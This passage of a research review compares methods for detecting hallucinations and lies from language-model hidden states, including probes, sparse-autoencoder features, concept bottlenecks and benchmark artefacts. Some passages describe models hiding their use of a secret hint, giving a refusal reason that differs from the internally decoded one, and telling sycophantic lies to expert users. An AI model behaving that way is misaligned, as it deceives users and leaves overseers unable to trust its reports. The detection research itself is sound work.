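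An SAE may lack a concept a user needs. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) examined an SAE with 65,536 features trained on an image model. The SAE lacked 27% of the concepts in one list and 45% in another, though both lists were related to its training images. They removed the least useful features and added a small bottleneck for concepts that users specify. Their results concern images, but an SAE trained on text could have similar gaps, and its training does not ensure a feature for "supported by source".

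Thousands of features are also too many for a readable explanation. Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *ANYBOTTLE*, select a small set for each task. Their method starts with an unconfined classifier on the same hidden states, called the teacher, and then adds one feature at a time:

1. It fits the teacher's outputs as well as possible with the features chosen so far. The part that they can't reproduce is the residual R.
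2. It takes the texts with the largest residuals and finds tokens that matter to the teacher but not to the current bottleneck.
3. Among the features active on those tokens, it adds the one that best matches the residual, measured by ‖c_jᵀR‖ / ‖c_j‖, where c_j lists the activations of feature j across all texts.

Selection stops when the bottleneck is nearly as accurate as the teacher or stops improving. The final classifier then learns to work with any number of features from the start of the list, so it can use a few for easy texts and more for hard ones.

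The table shows results for classifying news by topic and sentences in biomedical abstracts by role, such as stating a method or a result. The trained teacher is a small neural network, while the untrained teacher takes the class from a language model's next-token probabilities.

| Task and teacher | Teacher accuracy | All active SAE features | AnyBottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, trained | 90.5% | 90.4% (31,477 features) | 90.4% (94 features) |
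| Biomedical, trained | 76.1% | 73.6% (25,893 features) | 76.0% (100 features) |
| News, untrained | 69.7% | 88.3% (9,710 features) | 70.5% (30 features) |
| Biomedical, untrained | 27.9% | 70.9% (7,853 features) | 43.8% (23 features) |

With a good teacher, about a hundred features did as well as tens of thousands, few enough for a person to realistically check their names. But AnyBottle did far worse than a classifier that used all the features when the teacher was poor, because it selects features that reproduce the teacher's decisions, including its shortcuts. If the teacher for a hallucination detector relied on text style, the selected features would be few and readable, but they would describe style rather than hallucination. Both tasks are also largely about the content of the text, and hallucination may need more concepts or ones that the SAE lacks.

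A different approach lets a language model interpret the concepts. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) train an encoder that reads the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B and keeps the 16 most active of 32,768 concepts for each token. A decoder, a copy of Llama with small trainable additions, then answers questions about the model using only those concepts, such as what the model assumes about the user.

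The encoder has no access to the question, and the decoder receives concepts instead of the original hidden states, so the concepts need to be useful for many questions. Huang and colleagues first train both parts together on web text, with the encoder turning hidden states from 16 tokens into concepts that the decoder uses to predict the next 16 tokens. They then freeze the encoder and train the decoder to answer questions about user attributes.

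On two attributes left out of this training, gender and age, the decoder eventually matched a similar system that received the full hidden states. A version with an ordinary SAE as the encoder did poorly. But the bottleneck reduced performance on some more complex tasks.

Huang and colleagues report that the decoder can reveal when a model has used a secret hint, even if the model doesn't disclose it when asked. In another case, a model's refusal of a harmful request cited the user's safety, while the decoder's answer cited legal liability. Concepts with descriptions related to liability were active, which gives some support to the decoder's answer but doesn't by itself show that liability caused the refusal.

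A concept can also carry more information than its description conveys. In one example, a system message implied that the user was male, and the user asked about hormonal imbalances. The relevant concepts had descriptions such as "the name 'Luis' in various contexts", although that name didn't appear in the conversation. The concept apparently represented something about male users that its description left out. The decoder is a full language model and can learn to use such information, so the concept descriptions may not explain how it reached a correct answer.

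## Which method detects hallucinations best on the same data

When researchers give several methods the same hidden states and a few thousand labelled answers, logistic regression with a strong penalty on large weights usually does best. It beats the mean-difference direction by a wide margin, and more elaborate classifiers rarely improve on it. Most of the evidence comes from tests where the model reads pairs of prewritten true and false answers, so the ranking may not hold for text the model generates itself. No published comparison appears to include a concept bottleneck probe.

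### Three models and three datasets

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, compared about twenty detectors on three base models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B). They used 4,135 answers from TruthfulQA and two sets of dialogue replies, 20,000 from HaluEval and 5,848 from FaithDial. They saved the hidden state at the last token of each text and used five-fold cross-validation, testing on each fifth of the data after training on the other four.

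The table gives AUROC averaged over the three models. P(True) scores an answer by asking the model whether it is true.

| Method | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | FaithDial | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.594 | 0.445 | 0.560 | 0.533 |
| P(True) | 0.621 | 0.812 | 0.548 | 0.660 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 0.564 | 0.519 | 0.528 | 0.537 |
| Truthfulness Separator Vector | 0.812 | 0.677 | 0.642 | 0.710 |
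| Mean-difference direction | 0.818 | 0.866 | 0.817 | 0.834 |
| SAPLMA (small neural network) | 0.908 | 0.930 | 0.918 | 0.919 |
| Logistic regression, last layer | 0.895 | 0.936 | 0.917 | 0.918 |
| Logistic regression, middle layer | 0.924 | 0.954 | 0.946 | 0.941 |
| Logistic regression, best layer | 0.940 | 0.961 | 0.954 | 0.952 |
| Logistic regression, five layers averaged | 0.942 | 0.962 | 0.957 | 0.954 |

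The layer in the "best layer" row was chosen in hindsight, which a real user can't do. Lee and colleagues' method, LayerMix, does just as well without hindsight. It ranks the layers within the training data, fits a separate probe to each of the top five, and averages their probabilities. Using the middle layer instead lowers AUROC by only 0.013, but at a threshold that catches 90% of the false answers, LayerMix raised 15–20% fewer false alarms than the middle-layer probe.

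The comparison is unfair to some of the low-scoring methods. Park and colleagues designed the Truthfulness Separator Vector for a few dozen labelled answers that the model had generated, while the logistic probes here learned from thousands of labelled, prewritten ones. Contrast-consistent search uses no labels, and its score varies a lot between studies. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 0.85 for it on TruthfulQA with Mistral-7B and 0.80 with Qwen2-7B, far above the 0.564 in the table.

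The comparison also covers only part of representation engineering. Lee and colleagues cite Zou and colleagues for the mean-difference method, but they computed the direction from answers labelled true or false. They do not describe using the distinctive parts of Linear Artificial Tomography (LAT), which are prompts that name the concept and PCA on paired differences. The score of 0.834 is therefore for a simple mean-difference method, and LAT might do better or worse on these data.

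Logistic regression also scores highly on models of other sizes. Lee and colleagues repeated the test on 25 models with between 0.5 and 70 billion parameters. On TruthfulQA, the best-layer AUROC rose from 0.865 for the smallest model to 0.979 for the 70B version of Llama-3.1. They describe the increase as monotonic in every model family, but their results include exceptions. On HaluEval, for instance, the 70B Llama scored 0.965 and the 8B version 0.970. The overall trend is still clear, and it makes sense if larger models know more of the relevant facts.

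### Why the mean difference falls short

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a standard statistical method, corrects the mean-difference direction, δ, for variation in the hidden states that has nothing to do with truth:

w = Σ⁻¹δ

Here Σ is the within-class covariance matrix, which describes how much each entry of the hidden state varies among answers of the same class and how the entries vary together. Multiplying by its inverse reduces the weight of noisy entries. If all the entries were equally noisy and uncorrelated, the correction would not change the direction.

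Suppose hidden states have two uncorrelated entries, with δ = (2, 1) and variances of 4 and 0.25. The first entry differs more between true and false answers, but it is also much noisier. The corrected direction is (2/4, 1/0.25) = (0.5, 4), which relies mostly on the second entry. If the scores in each class follow a normal distribution with the same variance, then

AUROC = Φ(gap / √(2 × variance))

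where the gap is the difference between the two classes' average scores and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Direction | Gap | Variance of the score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, (2, 1) | 2×2 + 1×1 = 5 | 2²×4 + 1²×0.25 = 16.25 | 0.81 |
| Corrected, (0.5, 4) | 0.5×2 + 4×1 = 5 | 0.5²×4 + 4²×0.25 = 5 | 0.94 |

The gap is the same in both rows, so the whole improvement comes from lower noise. To see where it comes from, we can write the corrected direction as

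(0.5, 4) = (2, 1) − 1.5 × (1, −2)

The direction (1, −2) is perpendicular to the mean difference. True and false answers have the same average score along it, so on its own it gives an AUROC of 0.5. But its score varies with the noise in the first entry, so subtracting that score cancels much of the noise.

Lee and colleagues found that a probe using all the dimensions of the hidden states beats the mean-difference direction by 0.118 on average, and by at least 0.088 in each of the nine combinations of model and dataset. The other dimensions help only by cancelling noise, which is why detection fell to 0.499 when they removed the mean-difference direction.

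The fall to 0.499 is also weak evidence for a simple signal. Removing the difference between the class averages makes the logistic regression that best fits the training data give every entry a weight of zero, so a linear classifier would show the same fall on any dataset, however complicated the differences between its classes. The similar variation of true and false TruthfulQA answers around their averages is better evidence. The sizes of their main components of variation had correlations above 0.96.

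Estimating Σ is the hard part in practice. For hidden states of 4,096 numbers it has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and there may be only a few thousand answers to estimate them from. Shrinkage LDA replaces the raw estimate S with a compromise:

Σ = (1 − γ)S + γvI

where v is the average variance, I is the identity matrix and γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 1 the method returns the mean difference, and at γ = 0 it applies the full correction, errors included. It reached a mean AUROC of 0.920, which closes 73% of the gap between the mean difference (0.834) and penalised logistic regression (0.952). Lee and colleagues suggest that the remaining 0.032 may reflect hidden states that aren't normally distributed, or an advantage of the penalty itself.

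The penalty seems to matter. The penalised probe scored 0.952, while logistic regression without a penalty scored 0.928. Rescaling the hidden states so that every direction had the same variance lowered the penalised probe's score to 0.790. This rescaling magnifies directions that hardly vary, where the signal is mostly estimation error, and the penalty can no longer suppress their influence.

The size of logistic regression's lead is somewhat uncertain. In a separate comparison of low-dimensional methods, Lee and colleagues list a mean-difference method at 0.893 on TruthfulQA, but they don't say how it differs from the one that averages 0.818 there. Even against the higher figure, logistic regression leads by about 0.05.

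Cho and colleagues conclude that methods that model covariance add nothing, which seems at first to contradict the results above. Working with 11 models, they first reduced the hidden states to a few dimensions using partial least squares, which looks for directions whose scores vary with the label. In eight such dimensions, comparing a hidden state's distances to the average true answer and the average false answer scored within 0.02 of a trained probe.

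But the reduction probably already makes much of the correction. Partial least squares finds the mean difference as its first direction, and later directions improve on it. In the two-entry example, two directions would be enough to recover the corrected one. In Cho and colleagues' tests, the reduction raised the AUROC of the mean difference by 0.034 to 0.081. A logistic probe on the full hidden state was still better than the best reduced version for most of their models, typically by 0.02 to 0.07. So the two studies agree fairly well that the raw mean difference is not enough, but that a simple rule is enough after a good reduction.

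### When labels are scarce

In Lee and colleagues' tests, a three-dimensional version of partial least squares outperformed logistic regression on the full hidden state when there were 200 labelled examples or fewer, but logistic regression did better from about 500. Restricting the probe to three dimensions limits how much noise it can fit.

Cho and colleagues found a similar pattern on Qwen2-7B. Classifying by distance to the two averages scored within half a percentage point of logistic regression with up to 100 labels, and 1.2 to 1.5 points higher with 200 to 400. For GPT-2, a much smaller and older model, 25 labelled examples gave an AUROC of 0.69, about 90% of what the same method achieved with all the data.

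Someone with a few dozen checked answers therefore has little reason to prefer logistic regression, and may do better with class averages in a few well-chosen dimensions. LAT would also be most attractive with this little data, since it fits its direction on a handful of examples, but neither study tested it under those conditions.

### Linear and non-linear probes

On prewritten answers, a neural network seems to detect hallucinations about as well as a linear probe. Lee and colleagues trained a network with 256 hidden units on the same layer as their best logistic probe, and the two differed by at most 0.002 AUROC across all nine combinations of model and dataset.

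SAPLMA, also a neural network, scored only 0.919 in the same study. Non-linearity alone can't explain the lower score, since another network matched logistic regression. The network's size and training are a more likely cause. Such details can matter more than the choice of method. When Lee and colleagues strengthened the penalty on a logistic probe for instruction-tuned models, AUROC rose from 0.935 to 0.957. A new method could easily appear better by that much if it were well tuned and the linear probe were carelessly tuned.

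Lee and colleagues also tried a dozen designs more complicated than logistic regression, such as tracking how the hidden state changes from layer to layer or converting it into scores for words in the vocabulary, but none beat it. The best scored 0.890. These designs were simplified versions built to test particular ideas, so the published methods that inspired some of them may do better in their intended setting.

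*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) reports much the same result for quantised models. These models are compressed by storing each weight in only four bits, which lets a seven-billion-parameter model fit on a consumer graphics card. In all 12 combinations of three models and four datasets, a linear probe and a neural network with two hidden layers were within 0.01 AUROC of each other.

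| Dataset | Linear probe | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.904–0.915 | 0.908–0.925 |
| HaluEval (questions) | 0.997–0.998 | 0.998 |
| FEVER (Wikipedia claims) | 0.921–0.960 | 0.927–0.959 |
| Synthetic facts | 0.998–1.000 | 0.999–1.000 |

Each dataset had only 400 items, 80 of them for testing, so a difference of 0.01 in any one combination could easily be due to chance. Aiersilan also reports each probe's score at its best layer, which makes all the scores slightly too high. The agreement across 12 combinations is still fairly convincing evidence that neither kind of probe has a large advantage.

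The near-perfect scores on the synthetic facts are not informative. Aiersilan built this dataset from 78 facts, such as capitals and chemical symbols, with one true and one false statement for each. With only 156 different statements, a set of 400 almost certainly contains repeats, and a random split would put copies of the same statement in both the training and test data.

### Uncertainty scores on prewritten answers

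Probes look much better than uncertainty measures in these tests, but the comparison favours the probes. Aiersilan tested two methods that sample several new answers to a question and measure how much they differ. One compares the answers, and the other, INSIDE, compares their hidden states. Neither scored above 0.541 on any dataset.

The probe does better here because only its input depends on the answer being tested. Suppose the dataset pairs a question about Australia's capital with "Canberra" and "Sydney". The probe gets a different hidden state for each. A sampling method measures how much the model's own answers to the question vary, so it gives both prewritten answers the same score. With one true and one false answer per question, its AUROC would be close to 0.5 even if it were excellent at detecting errors in the model's own answers. Aiersilan makes the same point and does not treat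 the result as a weakness of sampling in general.

The same caution applies to Cho and colleagues' comparison with semantic entropy, which also relies on newly sampled answers. They report the following AUROC scores on TruthfulQA.

| Model | P(True) | Semantic entropy | Logistic probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
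| Qwen2-7B | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.94 |

Cho and colleagues attribute the gap to TruthfulQA's focus on misconceptions, which a model may state confidently. That is a good explanation for P(True), which assesses the prewritten answer. Semantic entropy is calculated from sampled answers, and their mismatch with the prewritten ones could also explain part of the gap.

The advantage of reading hidden states nearly disappears on ordinary questions. With Qwen2-7B, P(True) scored 0.93 to 0.95 and distance to the class averages scored 0.91 to 0.97 on science questions, commonsense questions and Wikipedia claims. Cho and colleagues say that semantic entropy also ties with probes on such questions, though the figures they highlight are for P(True). Mishra and colleagues found that a probe on medical answers only matched asking the model. If these results hold up, hidden states help most when the model is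 confidently wrong.

### What the high scores measure

An AUROC of 0.95 means that a probe can separate the two groups of answers, but the groups may differ in more than truth. One possible problem is the data split. Lee and colleagues used 4,135 answers to TruthfulQA's 817 questions, or about five per question, and several of these may be rewordings of each other. They describe folds stratified by class, so each has the same share of true answers, but they don't mention keeping all the answers to a question in the same fold. If they didn't, a probe could have classified a false answer correctly because it had trained on a reworded version.

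Cho and colleagues did keep each question's answers together. Their probes scored 0.92 on TruthfulQA for the instruction-tuned versions of both Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, compared with the 0.953 and 0.952 that Lee and colleagues report. The studies also differ in their penalties and how many answers they used, so the 0.03 difference is only a rough guide, but it suggests that any inflation is modest.

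Such leakage would help a probe with thousands of weights more than it would help the mean difference, which can memorise less, so it could explain some of the gap between them on TruthfulQA. It is unlikely to explain the gap on datasets with exactly one true and one false answer per question, because a probe that memorised the question from one answer would tend to give the other answer the same label, which would be wrong.

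Lee and colleagues showed that answer length alone gives an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.61, and that correcting for length changes the results by at most 0.003. Style is harder to rule out, because they didn't include a text-only baseline like the one that beat a detector based on internal states in *PARALLAX*.

Aiersilan's results give some reason to worry about HaluEval as a test of hallucination detection. A model wrote the dataset's false answers, and probes separate them from the correct ones almost perfectly. A much cruder measure, how widely the answer's last token spreads its attention over earlier tokens in the first layer, also separates them well, scoring 0.866 to 0.941 on its own. Aiersilan suggests that attention concentrates when the supplied passage supports the answer. However, the first layer has done very little processing, and the measure could equally reflect how many words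 the answer shares with the passage or how long the text is. The measure was much weaker on the datasets without a passage.

The mean-difference directions from different datasets are also close to perpendicular. Lee and colleagues found that their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged 0.12, compared with the 0.013 expected of random directions. A probe fitted to one dataset and then adapted with 500 examples from another averaged only 0.70, compared with 0.93 for a probe trained on the second dataset.

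Lee and colleagues interpret the low similarity as a sign that different kinds of hallucination have different directions. To support this, they split TruthfulQA into two halves with different question categories and found that the directions from the two halves had a similarity of 0.85, which shows that a change of topic doesn't change the direction much. But the two halves also share a format, a writing style and a way of labelling, so this test doesn't show whether the differences between datasets come from the type of hallucination or from how people built the data.

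They also argue that the mean-difference direction affects what the model does. In Qwen2.5-7B, they added multiples of it to the hidden state at layer 18 and measured accuracy on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions. Accuracy changed by 5.8 percentage points across the range they tested. Ten random directions gave accuracies between 32.1% and 34.2%, and the mean-difference direction went above that range at one extreme and below it at the other. The logistic probe's weights were better for detection but had almost no effect when used in the same way.

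This is moderate evidence, from one model and one dataset, that the direction isn't purely superficial. However, Lee and colleagues report that adding positive amounts of the direction improved accuracy, which contradicts their definition of it. They define the direction as pointing from factual to hallucinated answers, so adding it should make the model less truthful. They may have reversed a sign in the description, which would not change the size of the effect.

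### From prewritten to generated answers

Lee and colleagues tested whether their result carries over to text that a model writes. They had the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B answer the 817 TruthfulQA questions, which produced 447 factual and 370 hallucinated answers. They then scored these answers with the mean-difference direction computed from the prewritten answers. The AUROC was 0.477, slightly worse than guessing. The mean-difference direction computed from the generated answers was almost perpendicular to the original one, with a cosine of −0.095.

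They compare this with the 0.943 that their best probe reached on prewritten answers, but that probe uses the full hidden state. The mean-difference direction alone scored 0.815 on prewritten answers in the base version of the same model, so the like-for-like drop is from roughly 0.8 to 0.5, which is still a complete failure. The pilot is small, but it tests the use most people have in mind for a hallucination detector, which the ranking in the main table does not cover.

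Despite this failure, linear probes can work on generated text, since those that Obeso and colleagues trained on such text did well. A probe probably needs to be trained on the same kind of text it will be used on.

Larger probes may detect hallucinations better. In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) had Llama-2-7B answer questions about Wikipedia passages, some of which don't contain the answer. They used a second model, Mistral-7B, to label whether the passage supported each answer. They then trained five kinds of probe on Llama's hidden states from all 32 layers, saved for up to 96 generated tokens. The table gives the results on 5,000 separate test answers.

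| Probe | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Neural network on the average over all layers and tokens | 0.744 |
| Neural network on each layer's average over tokens | 0.807 |
| Transformer with several attention queries across layers | 0.829 |
| Transformer over all layers and tokens at once | 0.849 |
| Transformer within each layer, then across layers | 0.858 |

The best probe beats the simplest by 0.114, much more than any gain from non-linear probes on prewritten answers. But the study doesn't include a linear probe, and its simplest probe is a network whose input is an average of thousands of hidden states, which dilutes any signal confined to a few tokens or layers. Keeping the layers separate accounts for more than half of the gain. The rest might come from the transformer's ability to combine tokens in complex ways, or just from its access to individual tokens, which a linear probe applied to each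 token would also have.

The labels are another limitation, since a single judge model produced all of them. When the passage doesn't answer the question, the right response is to decline. Part of the task may therefore be recognising that the model has declined, which is much easier than spotting an invented fact. The probes add little computation, as even the slowest took about 7 milliseconds per answer, compared with 4.3 seconds to generate the answer.

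Lee and colleagues report that Liang and Wang (2025) also found that neural networks beat linear probes when scoring individual tokens of free-form text, and attribute the difference to the kind of test. This is plausible, because the last token of a short prewritten answer can summarise the whole claim, while a single token in a long answer may be part of an unfinished claim. Settling the question would require comparing well-tuned linear and non-linear probes on the same tokens of the same generated answers.

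### Sparse features against full hidden states

A concept bottleneck probe gives up some information in the hidden state to provide a readable explanation. The closest large test of how this loss affects performance used sparse autoencoders (SAEs). *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes on SAE features with probes on the full hidden state across 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mostly using Gemma-2-9B. One task was to tell true from false TruthfulQA answers. Others included identifying the programming language of a piece of code and judging whether a sentence is grammatical.

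The feature-based probe for each task was a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes. The competing methods were logistic regression, nearest neighbours, decision trees, a neural network and regression on principal components, all applied to the full hidden state.

To be realistic, the comparison simulates a practitioner who tries every available method and keeps the one that does best on validation data. It tests whether adding SAE probes to the options improves the practitioner's results on new data. With plenty of balanced training data, the practitioner would have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance would have dropped slightly.

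Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAE features to help most under difficult conditions, because a probe that can choose only among meaningful features should be less misled by noise. They varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024, the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and the share of wrong labels from 0 to 50%. SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement at any setting. On eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data, such as by being in another language, they often did worse than plain logistic regression.

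The SAE probes' measured advantage depended strongly on the baseline. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes using features from all the tokens of a text outperformed the competing methods on 19.6% of tasks when those methods used only the last token. When the competing methods also used all the tokens, the figure fell to 8.7%.

The SAE features did make it easier to see what a probe relied on. One feature separated human from AI-written text with an AUROC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The AI-written texts in that dataset usually ended in a full stop, while the human ones more often ended in a space. Checking which texts most strongly activated the logistic probe revealed the same pattern, so the SAE wasn't necessary to find it.

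Feature names could also mislead. A feature described as "names of researchers and scientific authors" identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989. Another feature, for mentions of living rooms, scored 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all. A hallucination probe built on such features could have a convincing explanation for every prediction and still fail on slightly different text.

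### The missing comparison

These results are only indirect evidence about concept bottleneck probes. They count against the idea that describing a hidden state in terms of concepts makes detection more accurate, or makes a probe more robust when data are scarce or change. A linear concept bottleneck probe could beat an unconstrained linear probe on accuracy mainly by doing better on new data, and SAE probes did not do better there.

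But an SAE may lack the concepts that matter for hallucination, whereas a concept bottleneck probe learns chosen concepts from labelled examples. Those labels could improve detection because they add information that neither an SAE probe nor an ordinary truthfulness probe has. The main results of Kantamneni and colleagues are also averages over 113 tasks, few of which concern truth.

No published study appears to have compared a concept bottleneck probe with a linear truthfulness probe and a representation-engineering direction on the same hallucination benchmark. It is therefore unknown whether a concept bottleneck probe would match the 0.95 that logistic regression scored on prewritten answers, or how well it would detect hallucinations in generated ones.

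A good AUROC in such a test would not show that the concepts explain hallucinations. Lee and colleagues found that a probe limited to 100 randomly chosen entries of the hidden state still scored 0.840, about as well as the mean-difference direction, because the signal is spread over so many entries. A bottleneck with 100 arbitrary scores might well do the same, even if each score were named after a concept. To show that the concepts matter, the bottleneck probe would have to beat a probe that uses the same number of random directions, and its scores would have to measure the named concepts accurately.

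## Why detectors fail on new data

A probe fails on new data when the feature it learned, such as the format of the prompt or an instruction to lie, no longer correlates with the label. Something like this probably happened to Lee and colleagues' mean-difference direction, which fell to 0.477 on answers the model itself generated. Concept bottleneck probes face this risk in addition to leakage, because each concept score also comes from a probe.

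### Benchmarks that give the answer away

*PARALLAX* tests 22 detectors on six datasets to find out how much their performance depends on how the benchmarks were built. According to the paper, four of the datasets (HaluEval, MedHallu, TruthfulQA and a set of legal questions) put the correct and the hallucinated answer in the same prompt. In the other two, RAGTruth and HaluBench, a model answered freely, and human experts or another model judged its answers.

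The text control compares answers by the words they contain, giving rare words more weight, and ignores the model's hidden states. If a detector's AUROC is within 0.05 of the control's, *PARALLAX* treats the score as a possible artefact. A score above 0.85 counts as validated only if it beats the control by more than 0.05 and the lower end of its 95% confidence interval is above 0.80.

The table gives AUROC for Llama-3.3-70B. DRIFT, a new method, is a logistic probe on the differences between hidden states at four depths. SAPLMA here is a logistic probe on one layer, not the original neural network.

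| Method | HaluEval | MedHallu | TruthfulQA | Legal | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| P(True) | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Text control | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.89 | n/a | 0.77 |

On HaluEval, DRIFT scored 0.96, but comparing words scored 0.98. When the model wrote its own answers to HaluEval questions, DRIFT's score fell to 0.62. This drop is the paper's best evidence that the original score came mostly from features of the benchmark.

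The control is weaker evidence because it needs the reference answer, which no detector in use would have. The reference partly reveals whether the tested answer is correct, so a high control score doesn't prove that a detector without the reference relied on wording. A classifier given only the question and the answer under test would be a fairer control.

Some of the paper's other conclusions don't match its tables. According to the text, every method scores between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but in the table one method scores 0.78 and another 0.39. The text control supposedly scores about 0.50 on freely generated answers, but the table gives 0.77 for HaluBench. DRIFT scores 0.55 on MedHallu in one table and 0.89 in another. SAPLMA's 0.54 on HaluEval is also surprising, since Aiersilan's linear probes scored above 0.99 on HaluEval questions.

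The HaluBench result seems more reliable. DRIFT and SAPLMA each averaged 0.88 there across 12 models, and on Llama-3.3-70B both clearly beat the text control. But DRIFT rarely worked on datasets it wasn't trained on. Of the 30 transfers between datasets, 26 scored between 0.45 and 0.61. Three fell below 0.35, meaning the probe mostly ranked true answers as more likely to be false than answers that were actually false.

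### Tasks with different error rates

A detector can also score well by recognising which task a prompt belongs to, because hallucination rates can differ between tasks. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) found this in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, using RAGTruth, which mixes question answering, summarisation and data-to-text (describing structured data in prose). LLaMA-2-7B hallucinated in 86% of its data-to-text answers, 52% of its answers to questions and 46% of its summaries.

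A deliberately naive detector flags every data-to-text answer and nothing else. The table compares its AUROC on LLaMA-2-7B with that of ReDeEP, one of the best detectors on RAGTruth at the time. ReDeEP measures how much the model attends to the source and how strongly the model's stored knowledge changes the prediction.

| Detector | Questions | Data-to-text | Summaries | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
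| Task only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| ReDeEP | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| SAPLMA | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Logistic regression | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.80 |

The naive detector can't distinguish between answers to the same task, so it scores 0.50 within each task. It reaches 0.71 on the mixture because hallucinated answers are more likely than sound ones to come from the data-to-text task. ReDeEP scores only 0.02 higher. A probe could easily use the same cue, since data-to-text prompts contain JSON and a logistic regression on the model's hidden states identified these prompts perfectly.

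Logistic regression still scored 0.64 to 0.69 within the tasks, so the hidden states contain some information about hallucination. This is also evidence against *PARALLAX*'s claim that such detectors fail completely on RAGTruth. RAGTruth is older than Llama-3.3-70B, so in *PARALLAX*'s tests that model was presumably given answers written by other models, which may be harder to judge.

The detectors' weak signal did not transfer to new data. After training on RAGTruth, they scored between 0.48 and 0.55 on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Within RAGTruth, a logistic probe trained on one task scored 0.45 to 0.56 on another, although at the layer used for this test it scored only 0.56 to 0.60 on its own task. ReDeEP doesn't train a classifier, but it still depends on settings tuned to a dataset. On Dolly, another test with source documents, its AUROC with LLaMA-3-8B was 0.62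 with settings tuned on Dolly and 0.50 with settings from RAGTruth.

These figures may exaggerate the failure of logistic regression. Its AUROC nearly always equals its reported recall, as would happen if both were calculated from yes-or-no predictions instead of scores. In that case, a badly placed threshold would lower the AUROC even if the probe ranked examples well. But SAPLMA's figures don't show this pattern, and it still scored only 0.55 on SQuAD, so the threshold probably doesn't explain the whole failure.

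### More than one kind of truth

A probe trained on geography might fail on flattery because the model represents the two kinds of falsehood differently. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) proposes that some truth directions apply to nearly every domain, some to a few and others to only one.

To test this, they wrote true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and ethical judgements. They also built a set of sycophantic lies by asking Llama-3.3-70B a science or mathematics question, then asking it again as a user who claimed expertise and preferred a particular answer. If the model switched to that answer, they counted the reply as a lie. Each lie has a control with the same question and user biography, in which the user preferred a different answer and the model kept its original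 one.

Probes trained on any of the five kinds of statement worked well on the other four but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, while a probe trained on such lies scored above 0.95. Part of the difference seems to come from the training that turns a base model into a chat assistant. Probes trained on factual and similar statements scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of the 70B model and 0.62 in the chat version.

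Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the domains together, and it did about as well on each as the best specialised probe. They conclude that a general truth direction exists and that training on one domain fails to find it. But a probe can work on every domain without a shared direction. Suppose factual truth shifts hidden states along (1, 0) and sycophancy shifts them along (0, 1). A probe for either is useless for the other, but a probe along (1, 1) detects both. The transfer among the five kinds of statement is therefore better evidence of something shared. The joint probe's score also comes from new examples of domains it was trained on, so it is little evidence of how the probe would do on a kind of lie left out of training.

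Another test set from Ying and colleagues makes it doubtful that the joint probe measures factual truth. The prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, so the user expects false statements, and they count a *true* statement as the lie. A probe that measured only truth should score close to 0 on this set, because it would rank every pair the wrong way round. The single-domain probes scored about 0.55. The joint probe scored well on both this set and ordinary facts, so it must respond to the instruction as well as to whether the statement is true.

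The plain cosine between two probe directions is a poor guide to whether one will work on the other's data. Ying and colleagues instead use

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = (w_Aᵀ Σ w_B) / √[(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A)(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)]

where Σ is the covariance of the hidden states in the test data. This gives little weight to the thousands of directions along which the states barely vary. It accounts for 98% of the variation in transfer scores, compared with 56% for the plain cosine. The nearly perpendicular directions that Lee and colleagues found between datasets may thus exaggerate how different the datasets are, although their transfer scores were poor too.

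The 98% is less impressive than it sounds, because the measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. One of those probes was trained on that dataset and classifies it almost perfectly, so any probe whose scores agree with it must also do well. Calculating the measure also requires labelled examples from the new dataset, and anyone who has those can test the probe directly.

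### Role-play and instructions to lie

Many lie detectors learn from replies a model gave after being told to be honest or dishonest, so they could learn to recognise the instruction rather than the lie. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin et al., 2026) tested this with 15 personas who hold false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a character from *1984*. Three models answered about 100 questions per persona, once in character and once as the ordinary assistant, producing 8,916 responses. A response counts as a lie if it contradicts what the assistant normally says, even if it suits the persona.

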